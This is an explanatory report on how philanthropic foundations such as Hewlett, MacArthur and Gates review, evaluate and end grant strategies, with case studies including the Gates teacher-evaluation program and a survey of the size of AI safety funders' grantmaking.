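# How foundations review, end and report failed programs, and what AI safety funders do

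## What are strategy reviews, program evaluations and failure reports?

A strategy review is a scheduled examination in which a charitable foundation decides whether to continue, change or end one of its lines of giving. A program evaluation is a study of what a set of grants achieved, usually done by outside researchers the foundation hires. A failure report is a document that a funder or charity publishes mainly to describe something that did not work. Large American foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Gates routinely review and evaluate their giving, and occasionally one publishes a frank account of a strategy that fell short. Funders of AI safety, who make grants to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, now give on a comparable scale, so this report also covers what they check afterwards and what they tell others.

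### How a foundation's money reaches its grantees

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from a single source, typically one family or company, and mainly makes grants to others. The IRS, the US tax authority, distinguishes it partly by its source of money from a public charity, which typically raises funds from many people and organizations. Most foundations must pay out at least 5% of their investment assets each year, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation Rules*. They must also file a yearly tax form that lists every grantee and amount. Most have no website, so that form is often the only public record of their work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What Is a Private Foundation?*. The list doesn't show whether the grants worked. Foundations also have no voters or shareholders to satisfy, so a foundation that wants to know what its grants achieved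 has to arrange an evaluation itself.

Large foundations divide their money by subject. *Evaluation Principles and Practices* (Twersky, Arbreton and Trivedi, 2019), the Hewlett Foundation's handbook for its staff, describes the usual layers. A program, such as education, contains several strategies. Each strategy is divided into substrategies, then clusters of related grants, then single grants. Program officers are the employees who know a field, recommend grants in it and manage them once senior managers or the board approve them. Some strategies rely heavily on an anchor grantee, an organisation that receives a large share of the money and works closely with the foundation as a partner.

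A strategy is a multi-year plan for one problem, with a goal, a budget and a set of grants meant to reach the goal. Its theory of change is the stated chain of steps connecting the grants to the goal. For example, Hewlett's Deeper Learning strategy, which began in 2010, aimed to have schools teaching higher-order skills to 8 million American students, about 15% of those in public schools, by 2017. Its theory of change was roughly that Hewlett would fund organisations that advanced helpful policies and spread the idea, schools would take up the teaching, and students who gained personal and social skills along with academic knowledge would do better in college, at work and as citizens. Each step is an assumption that could have proved wrong. Hewlett could have won the policies and seen no change in classrooms, or the classrooms could have changed without students doing any better.

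### Four documents that are easy to confuse

Many people in philanthropy use "review" and "evaluation" loosely, and a single strategy can produce all four of the documents below. They differ in who writes them and what happens afterward.

| Document | Who writes it | Who pays | Who reads it | What decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal strategy review | Program staff, sometimes with a consultant | The foundation | Its senior managers and board | Whether to renew, change or end the strategy |
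| Strategy retrospective | The staff or leaders responsible for the strategy | The foundation | Grantees, other funders, the public | Usually none of the foundation's own; it explains a decision already made |
| Third-party evaluation of a whole program | An outside research or consulting firm | Usually the foundation under study | Program staff first, then grantees and the public | The next strategy review |
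| Failure report | Staff of the funder or charity concerned | That same organisation | Donors, peers, people planning something similar | Other people's choices about whether to try the same thing |

Foundations make funding decisions in the internal review. Most Hewlett strategies go through a "refresh" about every five years. Twersky and colleagues recommend starting an outside evaluation of all or part of each strategy within three years of its start or last refresh, so that the findings arrive in time to affect those decisions. If the review leads to an exit (a planned end to funding in a field), the foundation may make exit grants. These final grants are often larger or longer than usual and give grantees time to replace the money.

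A strategy review draws on several studies. For the 2018 refresh of its Western Conservation strategy, Hewlett had a consultant pull together a retrospective evaluation, studies of separate grant clusters, a study of diversity among grantees, and research on how to work with rural communities. Twersky and colleagues think a single evaluation usually can't settle whether a strategy has succeeded, and they compare combining evaluations to quilting.

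These "third-party" evaluators are less independent than the term can suggest. At Hewlett, the program officer or director in charge of a strategy decides which part of it to evaluate, and usually hires the evaluator, manages the contract and checks the report before release. A central evaluation officer offers help, which program staff may decline. Hewlett asks evaluators to flag criticism of individual grantees in the draft so it can decide who should see that criticism. The foundation may also publish a summary or presentation instead of the full report.

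There are decent reasons for these rules. Harsh public criticism can damage a small charity, and a study that answers nobody's question tends to go unused. The handbook also tells evaluators to leave out flattery and to interview people who are not "cheerleaders". Even so, the subject of a published evaluation commissioned it, and the public version may be milder than the one the staff received.

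People writing a retrospective know why the foundation made each choice, which an outsider has to reconstruct from files and interviews, but they are judging their own work. They have often moved on to the next strategy by the time they write, and they may want it to look like a sensible successor to the old one.

A failure report starts with something that has already gone wrong, whereas an evaluation starts with a strategy and may find success, failure or a mixture. The failure may be much smaller than a strategy, such as a single project or a bad hire. A funder's failure reports can therefore teach a reader how things go wrong, but the number of reports doesn't show how often, because a funder that publishes five may just be more candid than one that publishes none.

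### What an evaluation can establish

Monitoring a single grant means checking whether the grantee did what it proposed, such as hiring staff, holding meetings or publishing a study. The program officer does this through the grantee's reports and conversation. Foundations also monitor strategies. Hewlett's staff pick "implementation markers", events that should happen along the way if the plan is on track. Both kinds of monitoring describe progress, whereas evaluating a program means asking how and why change did or did not happen across all its grants. A strategy can fail even when every grantee meets its targets, because the theory of change was wrong.

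The Hewlett Foundation began a strategy of grants to strengthen charities' management in 2004 but commissioned no evaluation of it until 2014. The evaluators found that the grants had mostly delivered what they promised in the near term, such as strategic plans and fundraising campaigns. They could not tell whether the charities were any stronger years later, because staff had not planned for that question early enough or collected data consistently.

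Deeper Learning went better in this respect. In 2013, Hewlett commissioned a formative evaluation, meaning one made while there is still time to change course, and it led staff to cut and concentrate their policy funding. Between 2014 and 2016, smaller studies of grant clusters each tested one part of the chain. A summative evaluation followed, meaning one made at or near the end of a program, or before a renewal, to judge what the program contributed. That evaluation covered 2010 to 2015 and examined the assumptions connecting the parts of the chain. The team used it in the refresh that began in late 2017.

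Saying that a program "contributed" to a result is a weaker claim than saying it caused the result. To show causation, an evaluator needs a counterfactual, which is credible evidence of what would have happened without the program. Sometimes that is possible. For example, Twersky and colleagues imagine an initiative that supports 100 local groups of teachers who learn from one another. A foundation could choose by lot which districts get such groups, then compare how much students learn in districts with and without them. Nobody can do this with a national law or an arms treaty, because there is only one of each, and elections, wars and other donors' campaigns all affect it at the same time.

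Most evaluators of whole strategies therefore claim only contribution, meaning that the program was one of the things that helped. They check whether each step in the theory of change happened, and in the right order. Then they list rival explanations, such as a new government or another funder's campaign, and look for evidence that would rule them out. One common method, process tracing, looks for the evidence that a suspected cause would have left in a single case. For example, if a grantee's briefing changed an official's mind, there should be signs of it in drafts, in the timing or in the official's own recollection. Twersky and colleagues concede that most evaluations of Hewlett's strategies cannot definitively show that the funded work caused the impact.

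A finding that a program contributed to a result can be true whether the program accounted for 5% of the result or 90%, so funders can't use it to compare how much programs achieve per dollar. Even strong evidence that a grantee caused a result doesn't show how much difference the foundation's money made. If another donor would have paid for the same work, the foundation's grant changed less than the grantee's success suggests.

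### When failure is part of the plan

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the rest. Its best-known advocate is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was open to work more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as exactly as promising as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. For a funder who accepts this, a failed grant doesn't prove that the decision was bad, so the funder has to judge the whole portfolio and the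 reasoning behind each grant. That makes real failure harder to recognise, because ten independent grants that each have a 10% chance of success will all fail about 35% of the time, however well the funder chose them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, accepts in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that such grants offer little chance to learn and adjust along the way, but argues that the possible gains can more than make up for it. Whether they do depends on the funder's initial estimates of the odds, which weak feedback leaves untested.

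### The AI safety funders and their size

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund is itself one of the funders, and it describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M (estimate) | $1B (estimate) | The funder's own announcement |
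| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Partial announcements; no list of its AI grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (target) | A hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | A ceiling for all its causes, not only AI |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M (target) | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Expected payout of its main 2026 round |
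| Lightcone Commons | $0 (launched in 2026) | $45M (estimate) | The funder's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | Manifund's guess; no totals published |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M (estimate) | Extrapolated from January to October |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M (estimate) | Money left at the old fund's closure in August 2026 |

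Coefficient made up about 70% of the 2025 giving in the table and a little over half of what the funders expect to give in 2026. These shares are imprecise because the funders also give to and through one another, so some dollars appear twice.

Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is less certain than a single figure suggests. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the published grants of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from one for AI and $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by Coefficient, reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The two totals for 2025 cover different sets of grants. Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion to the same work in 2026, and committed $352 million of it in August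 alone. Its public database omits some of the largest recent grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, so outsiders cannot yet compile the complete list of grants they would need to evaluate the whole portfolio.

Several of these funders also work differently from a classic foundation, which makes it less obvious than at Hewlett who is responsible for a strategy and so who would order a review of it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of Coefficient's money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple chose not to hire their own foundation staff. Instead, Coefficient researches causes and recommends grants to them and to other donors. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, part-time recommenders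 propose grants and two donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, pay for them. On Manifund's platform, individual "regrantors" choose grants independently.

A funder does not always have a single strategy to review. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) says the organisation has no single theory of change for making AI go well and spreads its bets across many possible futures. An evaluator could still test the reasoning behind each group of grants, much as Hewlett's evaluators tested parts of Deeper Learning. Lack of money need not prevent this work. Hewlett's benchmark for evaluation spending is 1.5% to 2% of its grantmaking budget, which would provide $15 million to $20 million for evaluation on a billion dollars in grants.

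## How does a large foundation decide to end a strategy?

At a foundation with no closing date, the board of trustees decides when to leave a field, as Behrens and Gordillo explain in *Foundation Exits* (2019). Hewlett and MacArthur have fairly detailed written procedures for the staff who prepare the evidence, covering what to evaluate and how to treat grantees during an exit. But in practice, many strategies end because a new president arrives, the budget tightens or a deadline expires. An evaluation may be one of several reasons, or may arrive after the decision.

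### Hewlett's four stages

Since 2016 Hewlett has used an approach it calls outcome-focused philanthropy, which divides the life of a strategy into the stages of origination, implementation, refresh and exit. Foundations have usually evaluated only at the last two stages, but Twersky and colleagues want Hewlett's staff to evaluate at all four.

At origination, staff write an evaluation plan alongside the strategy. They list their most important questions and when answers would be most useful, the assumptions the strategy depends on, and the groups of grants that most need checking. They should also record conditions before the grants begin, as a baseline for later evaluations. Hewlett sometimes makes exploratory grants first. In February it announced $10 million of them for work on technology and security, and it later launched a $100 million initiative covering AI, biotechnology and quantum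 computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026).

During implementation, program staff commission the outside evaluations and update their plan every year. They prioritize work where a funding decision is coming up, the approach is unproven, a failure could damage the strategy or Hewlett's reputation, or the grants are large.

Twersky and colleagues advise against asking whether a theory of change was "successful", because nobody has said whether success means getting 60% or 80% of what the team hoped for. In their example of the local teachers' groups, they would instead ask how far teachers adopted the new methods and how much their students' learning improved. They also want staff to consider beforehand what evidence would change their minds. If nothing would, or if such evidence would cost too much, staff should reconsider paying for the evaluation. This saves money on studies nobody will use,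 but a team that is very sure of an assumption could use the advice to avoid testing it. The recommendation to start some outside evaluation within three years only partly prevents that, since the team can pick a different part of the strategy to evaluate.

At the refresh, staff combine the evaluations they already have and commission another if something important is missing. A refresh often changes a strategy without ending it. For three years, an outside evaluator worked alongside the staff of Hewlett's Madison Initiative, which works on political polarization in the US Congress. The evaluator tested the initiative's assumptions on outsiders, and the team stopped trying to reverse polarization and instead aimed to help political institutions cope with it. Staff used the findings in 2016 when they asked the board to renew and expand the initiative, according to *The Value of our Evaluations*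 (Arbreton, Trivedi and Twersky, 2018).

The five-year schedule can slip by several years. Hewlett last updated its strategy for grants to improve philanthropy in 2013 and planned to introduce the next one in 2025. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Philanthropy Program*, the review included a survey of grantees, interviews with experts and focus groups. Staff were considering whether to focus less on helping funders reach their own goals and more on what charities need from funders.

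If Hewlett decides to end a strategy, staff commission a final evaluation to sum up its achievements and lessons. Some staff told Arbreton and colleagues that these evaluations were of limited use to them because they came too late to change the strategy. Other teams can still benefit, as when Hewlett drew on the evaluation of its closed nuclear security program for its guidance on exits.

### How much Hewlett spends on evaluation and what it gets

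In 2013 Hewlett's board set a target of spending about 2% of program grants on evaluation within three years, which the foundation missed. Arbreton and colleagues found that spending rose from 0.7% of program grants ($1.5 million) in 2013 to 0.8% in 2014, 1.1% in 2015 and 1.3% ($3.1 million) in 2016. These percentages exclude grants that belong to no strategy and a few exceptionally large ones. The median value of a contract for a new evaluation roughly doubled over the same period, from $69,000 to $137,000.

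Staff had money for evaluations and could not convert it into grants, so they had little to gain by leaving it unspent. But they paused evaluations during long refreshes and when colleagues left, and some doubted that the time and money would be worthwhile. The grants budget was also growing, which made a fixed percentage harder to reach. The foundation then set a benchmark of 1.5% to 2%. *Making Evaluation Matter* (Buchanan, 2013) reports that the median foundation in a 2011 survey of chief executives spent 2% of its grantmaking budget on evaluation. Hewlett's figure covers only outside studies that program staff commissioned directly, and other foundations may count more kinds of work as evaluation.

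Arbreton and colleagues also rated 46 evaluations from 2009 to 2016, using the documents and interviews with the staff who had commissioned them.

| Share of Hewlett's evaluations that… | 2009–2012 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| stated clearly how staff would use the findings | 59% | 83% |
| acknowledged the limits of their methods | 12% | 55% |
| compared results with a benchmark or other reference point | 29% | 38% |
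| informed decisions about a whole strategy or substrategy | 71% | 38% |
| informed decisions about particular grants or grantees | 59% | 52% |
| reached the public in some form | 29% | 45% |

The evaluations became clearer and more open about their weaknesses, but most still didn't compare their results with anything. This is a serious gap when deciding whether to end a strategy, because slow progress may be normal for the field. The fall in the use of evaluations in strategy-level decisions is probably less serious than it looks. Arbreton and colleagues attribute part of it to Hewlett commissioning more exit evaluations and more studies of small groups of grants, which staff wouldn't normally use to redirect a whole strategy.

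Fewer than half of the later evaluations became public, although Hewlett's policy is to publish something from every one. Staff said it took time to work out how to present findings without harming grantees, and some evaluators had delivered only slides. Twersky then ran the Hewlett office that helped staff with evaluations, so the study partly examined that office's own work. The study also treats use of an evaluation as a sign of its value, but staff can use a report without making a better decision.

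An evaluation can lead a foundation to end some grants but continue the strategy, as one did with Deeper Learning, Hewlett's schools strategy. Staff and the evaluator rated each policy grantee on its capacity to influence policy and on how closely its work matched the strategy. Hewlett moved toward longer, larger and more flexible grants for organizations that scored high on both, and gave "tie-off" (exit) grants to those that scored low on both. When staff had to choose between strong organizations with somewhat different aims and weak ones that shared Hewlett's, they put more money into the strong ones and tried to bring their work closer to the strategy.

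### MacArthur's big bets

MacArthur put time limits on its main strategies from the start. When Julia Stasch became president in 2014, the foundation listed 18 programs on its website, plus special projects and research networks. Stasch wanted fewer, larger efforts that each aimed for major change within a set period, and she called them "big bets". By the time she left in 2019, MacArthur was winding down 13 other areas of work to make room for them, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

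By early 2024 MacArthur had put about $1.05 billion into four programs: nuclear weapons ($130.2 million, closed in 2023), Nigeria ($139.5 million, due to end in 2024), criminal justice ($323.1 million, due to end in 2025) and climate ($458.7 million, due to end in 2026). It paid outsiders to assess the programs' progress while they ran. In February 2021 MacArthur published an assessment that found no clear path to the nuclear program's goals in the time allowed, and told nuclear grantees it was leaving the field.

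When a strategy is about to close, staff work through a short list of questions, the MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*. They first choose between three ways of stopping:

- An *end* suits work whose grantees and networks can cope without the money. MacArthur typically tells them about a year ahead.
- An *exit* may follow because the time and budget have run out, the foundation has reached its goals, or the work isn't going as expected. Staff make a plan to limit harm to grantees, which may take two to three years to carry out.
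- A *legacy* phase typically lasts two to five years. MacArthur spends more money to protect what the strategy achieved, publish its lessons and prepare the ground for other funders.

An exit or legacy phase can include a final project, called a "capstone". Staff then write an exit paper, in which they explain why the work is ending, what it accomplished and what evidence they have for that. They list the current grants, marking those to anchor grantees and to organizations that MacArthur has funded for ten years or more. They also propose yearly budgets for the last phase and assess the risks to grantees, the field and MacArthur's reputation. The paper is a useful record, but it can't do much to test the decision, because staff write it after the foundation has chosen to stop.

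A foundation can end a strategy and still fund work on the same subject. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch, told Inside Philanthropy that MacArthur would probably still fund climate work after 2026, under a different strategy. Palfrey argues that a foundation that never ends programs cannot respond to new problems or take on new grantees. Grantees complain that some problems take too long to fit a deadline. The head of an Illinois prison watchdog, for example, said its work often takes many years to produce a particular change. A time limit forces a decision that a foundation might otherwise keep postponing, but staff choose the limit at the beginning, when they know least about how long the work will take.

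### What triggers the decision

MacArthur's staff questions give four possible reasons for ending a strategy: the planned time is up, results came faster than expected, results didn't come, or outside events have made success impossible. Foundations also end strategies for reasons that have little to do with results. The 17 foundations that completed Behrens and Gordillo's survey in 2018 most often cited changes in their finances, leadership or funding priorities. The sample is very small, drawn from 134 invitations, but Kibbe (2017), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, heard similar accounts in interviews with 19 foundation staff, grantees, consultants and others who had been through an exit.

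In one of Kibbe's cases, a foundation's new leaders wanted money for their own ideas and proposed ending an initiative after five years. An outside evaluation recommended continuing. The foundation kept the initiative but cut it back to what was working and put more effort into changing whole systems. Some grantees may have lost their funding. The evaluation could influence the decision because it arrived before the decision was final and the new leaders were willing to listen.

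Laila Bell, a vice president of the Skillman Foundation in Detroit, told Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, that foundations seldom, "if at all", end a strategy because they have solved the problem.

| Trigger | Example | What an evaluation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Rare, according to Bell | Whether the gains are real and likely to last |
| Time expired | MacArthur's criminal justice and climate bets | Whether to extend the work or start a different strategy in the same field |
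| Goal out of reach | MacArthur's nuclear program | Whether the plan was wrong or just needed longer |
| New leadership | The 13 areas MacArthur wound down under Stasch | What the foundation would lose by stopping |
| Changed context | Cuts in US government funding that make other needs more urgent | Which of the original assumptions no longer hold |

These triggers often occur together, and the foundation chooses which one to announce. A new president who wants to spend the money elsewhere may also sincerely believe that the old goal is out of reach, so a published reason may not be the whole explanation.

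For years the Gates Foundation planned to close 20 years after its founders' deaths, but it now plans to close in 2045, which will end any strategy still running. Elizabeth Dale, who works with about 20 foundations that are spending down their endowments, told Newsday that no foundation of its size has done this before. A strategy begun in 2040 can run for five years at most, but the closing date doesn't determine which strategies staff should stop first. Planners also have to think about who will continue the work. Governments and other donors may find it hard to take over if several large programs end at about the same time.

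### Leaving with care

Most advice on exits is to give grantees enough warning, enough money for the transition and help finding other funders. Foundations seem to rate themselves higher on this than grantees rate them. In Behrens and Gordillo's survey, 64% of foundations that had exited said they had helped grantees build up their organizations, for instance in fundraising or management, but only 6% of nonprofits that had lost a funder reported such help. Of the foundations, 64% also had a formal exit plan, and most of those said grantees had contributed to it, but no nonprofit reported taking part in one. However, these figures come from 14 foundations and 18 nonprofits, and the two groups may have been describing different exits.

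How much warning a grantee needs depends on its relationship with the foundation. *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) recommends reducing grants over at least a year where possible. One of Kibbe's interviewees thought that a grantee with a two-year project might need only eight months' warning before the end, but that an organization with long and heavy support needs more. Staff at one foundation were due to meet all their grantees at a conference when they learned, about three weeks beforehand, that the foundation was leaving the field. They had no further money to offer. Announcing an exit very early can cause needless worry, but leaving the date vague is probably worse. The Foundation Review's *Exit Strategies* (2017) reports that Hewlett kept extending its nuclear program, and that the uncertainty about when it would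 stop disappointed people inside and outside the foundation.

Nearly everyone Kibbe interviewed recommended planning the exit before making the first grant, but almost none of the funders had done it. A full exit plan may be too much to ask of a funder that doesn't yet know whether a strategy will work. It could at least tell grantees at the start roughly how long the money might last and what would make the foundation leave.

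Exit grants cost money that program staff would usually rather spend on new work. One foundation in Kibbe's study dealt with this by cutting every unit's budget by 25% and putting the savings into a transition fund. Staff could apply to it for final grants to organizations they were dropping. In one recent exit, Skillman reduced its grants over three years and gave more to the organizations that would suffer most, such as small grassroots groups and those led by people of color. It added separate money for fundraising, planning and similar needs, because charities tend to spend a flexible grant on the people they serve and neglect their own finances. A nonprofit staff member told Behrens and Gordillo that general support was valuable while it lasted but very hard to replace.

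When MacArthur stopped funding work on nuclear weapons, it gave grantees about three years' notice and $30 million in final grants, part of which was general support. MacArthur also helped one climate grantee, the Alliance for Tribal Clean Energy, win $1.5 million from another fund. The grantees Inside Philanthropy interviewed were all grateful for how MacArthur had treated them, though some also hoped it would fund them again.

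Replacement money is hardest to find when the departing funder dominates the field. MacArthur provided a quarter of US foundation money for criminal justice reform from 2014 to 2018. More than half of Kibbe's cases involved a foundation that had led its field, and one funder said its central role had discouraged other donors. Some of these foundations had created organizations that could not survive without them. Coefficient Giving would face a similar problem if it left AI safety, because it expects to provide more than half of the main funders' money in that field in 2026.

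All this advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The advice rests mostly on the recollections of people who took part, and Kibbe found many interviewees through other interviewees. Behrens and Gordillo found little research on which exit methods work. Foundations rarely check years later which grantees survived, so nobody knows whether reducing funding over three years saves more organizations than reducing it over one year with the same total budget. Skillman has at least commissioned an outside evaluation of its own exit, which will examine whether the foundation kept to its announced principles and how its grantees experienced the process.

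## What did outside evaluators find in Gates Foundation programs?

Schools record test scores and graduation rates for nearly every student, so researchers can often estimate the size of a schools program's effect rather than say only that it contributed. The Gates Foundation has paid for research of this kind on two of its largest efforts in American education. The foundation changed course on its teacher-evaluation program shortly before the final report, which supported the change. It ended its small high schools effort about two years before the first strong evidence came out, and that evidence was favorable in New York.

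### The plan to improve teaching

In the *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates*, Gates cited research that student achievement varies half as much between schools as among classrooms in the same school. He concluded that getting a great teacher matters more to a child than getting into a great school, and announced a new strategy focused on teachers.

The strategy's largest test was the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, which began in the 2009–10 school year in three school districts and four California networks of charter schools, which are publicly funded but operate outside the usual district system. The districts were Hillsborough County in Florida, Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania, and Memphis in Tennessee, whose district merged with the surrounding Shelby County district during the program. The charter networks were Alliance, Aspire, Green Dot and Partnerships to Uplift Communities.

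*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program was meant to work. Each site would score its teachers by combining classroom observations with the growth in their students' test results. Managers would use the scores to decide whom to hire, keep and dismiss, what training each teacher needed, and who should get bonuses or more senior roles. Teaching would improve, and low-income minority students would get a larger share of the good teachers. These students' test scores and graduation rates would then rise sharply.

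The program cost $575 million through 2016, including $212 million from Gates, according to the 2018 report. Most of the rest came from the sites' own budgets and federal grants. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) revised the total to $597 million and the foundation's share to $237 million. Neither total includes the time staff spent evaluating teachers. RAND, the research organization that led the study, valued that time at $73 million for 2014–15 alone. In Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, Jay Greene, an education researcher at the University of Arkansas, counts that amount for each of seven years, which brings his estimate of the full cost to over $1 billion. His estimate is probably too high, because the sites spent part of the early years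 designing their systems.

### How the evaluators estimated the effects

The foundation picked RAND at the start of the program, and RAND worked with the American Institutes for Research. Over six years, the two organizations surveyed and interviewed staff, tracked which policies each site adopted, and analyzed student results.

The evaluators estimated effects on students with a method called difference in differences. It takes the change in an outcome at a participating site and subtracts the change at similar schools in the same state that did not take part. Suppose the graduation rate rose from 70% to 76% in a participating district and from 68% to 72% at the comparison schools. The estimated effect would be 2 percentage points (6 minus 4), because the district would presumably have gained 4 points anyway. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without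 the program, even if they started at different levels.

### What the sites carried out and what improved

| Part of the plan | What the sites did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Score every teacher | All adopted structured observations and a combined score | Almost all teachers scored as effective; by the end, only 1% to 2% scored as ineffective in most sites |
| Keep good teachers and remove weak ones | Offered bonuses; the districts set criteria for tenure and dismissal | Good teachers were no more likely to stay; weak ones were more likely to leave |
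| Match training to each teacher's needs | Offered coaching, workshops and online material, with little matching | Little evidence that teaching improved |
| Reward good teachers with pay and promotion | Paid bonuses and created some specialist roles, but no full career ladder | In Hillsborough, 90% of teachers favored extra pay for outstanding teaching, but 32% said the district's system motivated them |
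| Give low-income minority students better teachers | Paid some teachers to move to high-need schools | No general improvement, and a decline in Hillsborough |

The sites did best at the first step, measuring teachers' performance, but the scores became less informative. Principals told the researchers they would rather help weak teachers than dismiss them. Unions objected once the scores began to affect pay and jobs. Pittsburgh lowered its thresholds at least once during negotiations so that fewer teachers would risk a low rating, according to Chalkbeat's *The Gates Foundation bet big on teacher evaluation*.

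RAND also calculated its own "value-added" scores, which estimate how much each teacher contributed to students' test results. At some sites the official scores of newly hired teachers rose while their value-added scores did not, and RAND attributed the rise to more generous ratings. If the foundation had relied on the official scores, it could have mistaken the rise for success.

In all three districts, low-income minority students already had teachers who were about as effective as other students' teachers, or slightly better. The plan had assumed their teachers were worse, as some earlier research suggested. Moving good teachers to poorer schools was also harder than expected. Staff in Hillsborough's central office said teachers turned down the bonuses because they expected lower value-added scores at those schools.

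The researchers made 11 estimates of the program's effect on student achievement in 2014–15, covering different subjects, age groups and sites. Eight showed no statistically significant effect. Two showed significant positive effects, for high school reading in Pittsburgh and in the charter networks, and one showed a significant negative effect, for mathematics in grades 3 to 8 in the charter networks. Chance alone would usually produce about one significant result in every 20 estimates, so these three results are weak evidence about the program as a whole.

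The graduation figures, which Greene took from an appendix to the report, look worse. Shelby County's graduation rate fell relative to its comparison schools in every year but one, by as much as 15.7%, and the charter networks' rate fell by as much as 6.6%. Hillsborough's dropout rate rose by about 1.5% in one year. Only Pittsburgh improved, with dropout rates 1.3% to 3.5% lower, depending on the year.

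Greene argues that RAND's summary is too favorable and that combining all the sites and years would probably show that the program lowered test scores, but did not do that calculation. The largest fall in graduation rates was in the district that went through a merger, which could have affected the figures independently of the teacher ratings. The evidence of harm is worrying but much weaker than the evidence that the program missed its goals.

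### Which findings survive the objections

In Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?*, Matthew Kraft, who teaches education and economics at Brown University, describes three main weaknesses in the study's estimates. The study covered only seven districts and networks, it had little data from before the program, and many states were introducing similar reforms at the same time.

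The small number of sites is a limitation, even though they taught a great many students, because a merger or a new superintendent affects a whole district at once. The comparison can't separate the effects of such events from the effect of the program. With more districts, they would tend to cancel out. The method also assumes that the participating sites weren't already improving faster or slower than their comparison schools, and the short baseline makes this hard to check.

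The state reforms could have hidden a real benefit. Three of the four states introduced teacher evaluations with consequences for jobs or pay during the program, so many comparison schools were using some of the same practices. If rating teachers had raised scores in both groups, RAND could have found no difference between them.

However, later research makes this unlikely. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner, Kraft and colleagues, 2025) used differences in when states adopted these reforms to estimate their effect across the country. It found average effects very close to zero, precisely enough to rule out gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations in achievement or 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation. A gain of 0.017 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 50.7th percentile.

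Rating teachers may work in some places despite the national average. In an earlier version of the study, student performance rose in about six states and fell in about six others, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Studies of reforms in Chicago, Cincinnati and Washington, DC have found better results than RAND did. Some of this variation may be chance, but a district with stable leadership and strong support from teachers could plausibly do better than average.

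Kraft concludes that RAND's study can still rule out the moderate to large gains that supporters of the reforms expected. That seems right, particularly because the Gates Foundation chose sites that were committed to the changes and gave them unusually generous funding. A small benefit or harm remains possible. The findings about what the sites did are also fairly reliable, because they don't depend on the comparison schools.

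Stecher and colleagues could not establish why the program failed. They suggest that the sites may not have carried out the plan fully, that changes in state policy may have interfered, that the reforms may have needed more time, that the theory behind them may have been wrong, or some combination of these. The reason matters to a funder, who might retry a program that was poorly carried out but not one based on a wrong theory.

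Outside experts disagree about this too. Kraft told Chalkbeat that the districts were well placed to carry out the reforms, which suggests that the package itself had limited potential. But in Education Next, he argues that bonuses of a few thousand dollars were too small to change how teachers worked or attract better ones. *An Expensive Experiment* (Will, 2018) reports that Daniel Goldhaber, an education researcher at the University of Washington whose center receives Gates money, blames a lack of political will. Bleiberg and colleagues (2023), in the working-paper version of their national study, found little evidence that more rigorous evaluation systems did better. This counts somewhat against the idea that a stricter version of the plan would have worked.

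### What Gates said and changed

Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) found in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, an interim report on the program's results through 2013–14, that five of six achievement estimates had recently been rising. They thought the reforms might be heading toward a positive effect after a few years of little or negative impact. By the final report, that effect had mostly not appeared.

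In October 2017, eight months before that report came out, Bill Gates announced that the foundation would "no longer directly invest in teacher evaluation". Preliminary results had already suggested that the program was not producing widespread gains. The foundation planned to put $1.7 billion into schools, focusing on better curricula and on networks of middle and high schools that would spread good practices. It would also keep collecting data on teacher evaluation.

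When the final report appeared in June 2018, Allan Golston, who ran the foundation's US program, said the work had "led to critical conversations" and that the foundation had "taken these lessons to heart". *The Gates Foundation Spent Millions to Improve Teacher Effectiveness* (Bach, 2018) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which Golston said the foundation would now support "locally driven solutions". That is a real change from asking seven sites to adopt one model. But Golston described the new direction much more clearly than what had been wrong with the old one.

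*Variation in Improvement Among Schools in the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching*, a later study by the foundation, RAND and the American Institutes for Research, examined why some participating schools had improved more than others. Its findings can suggest ideas to test, but in any large group of schools a few will improve by luck.

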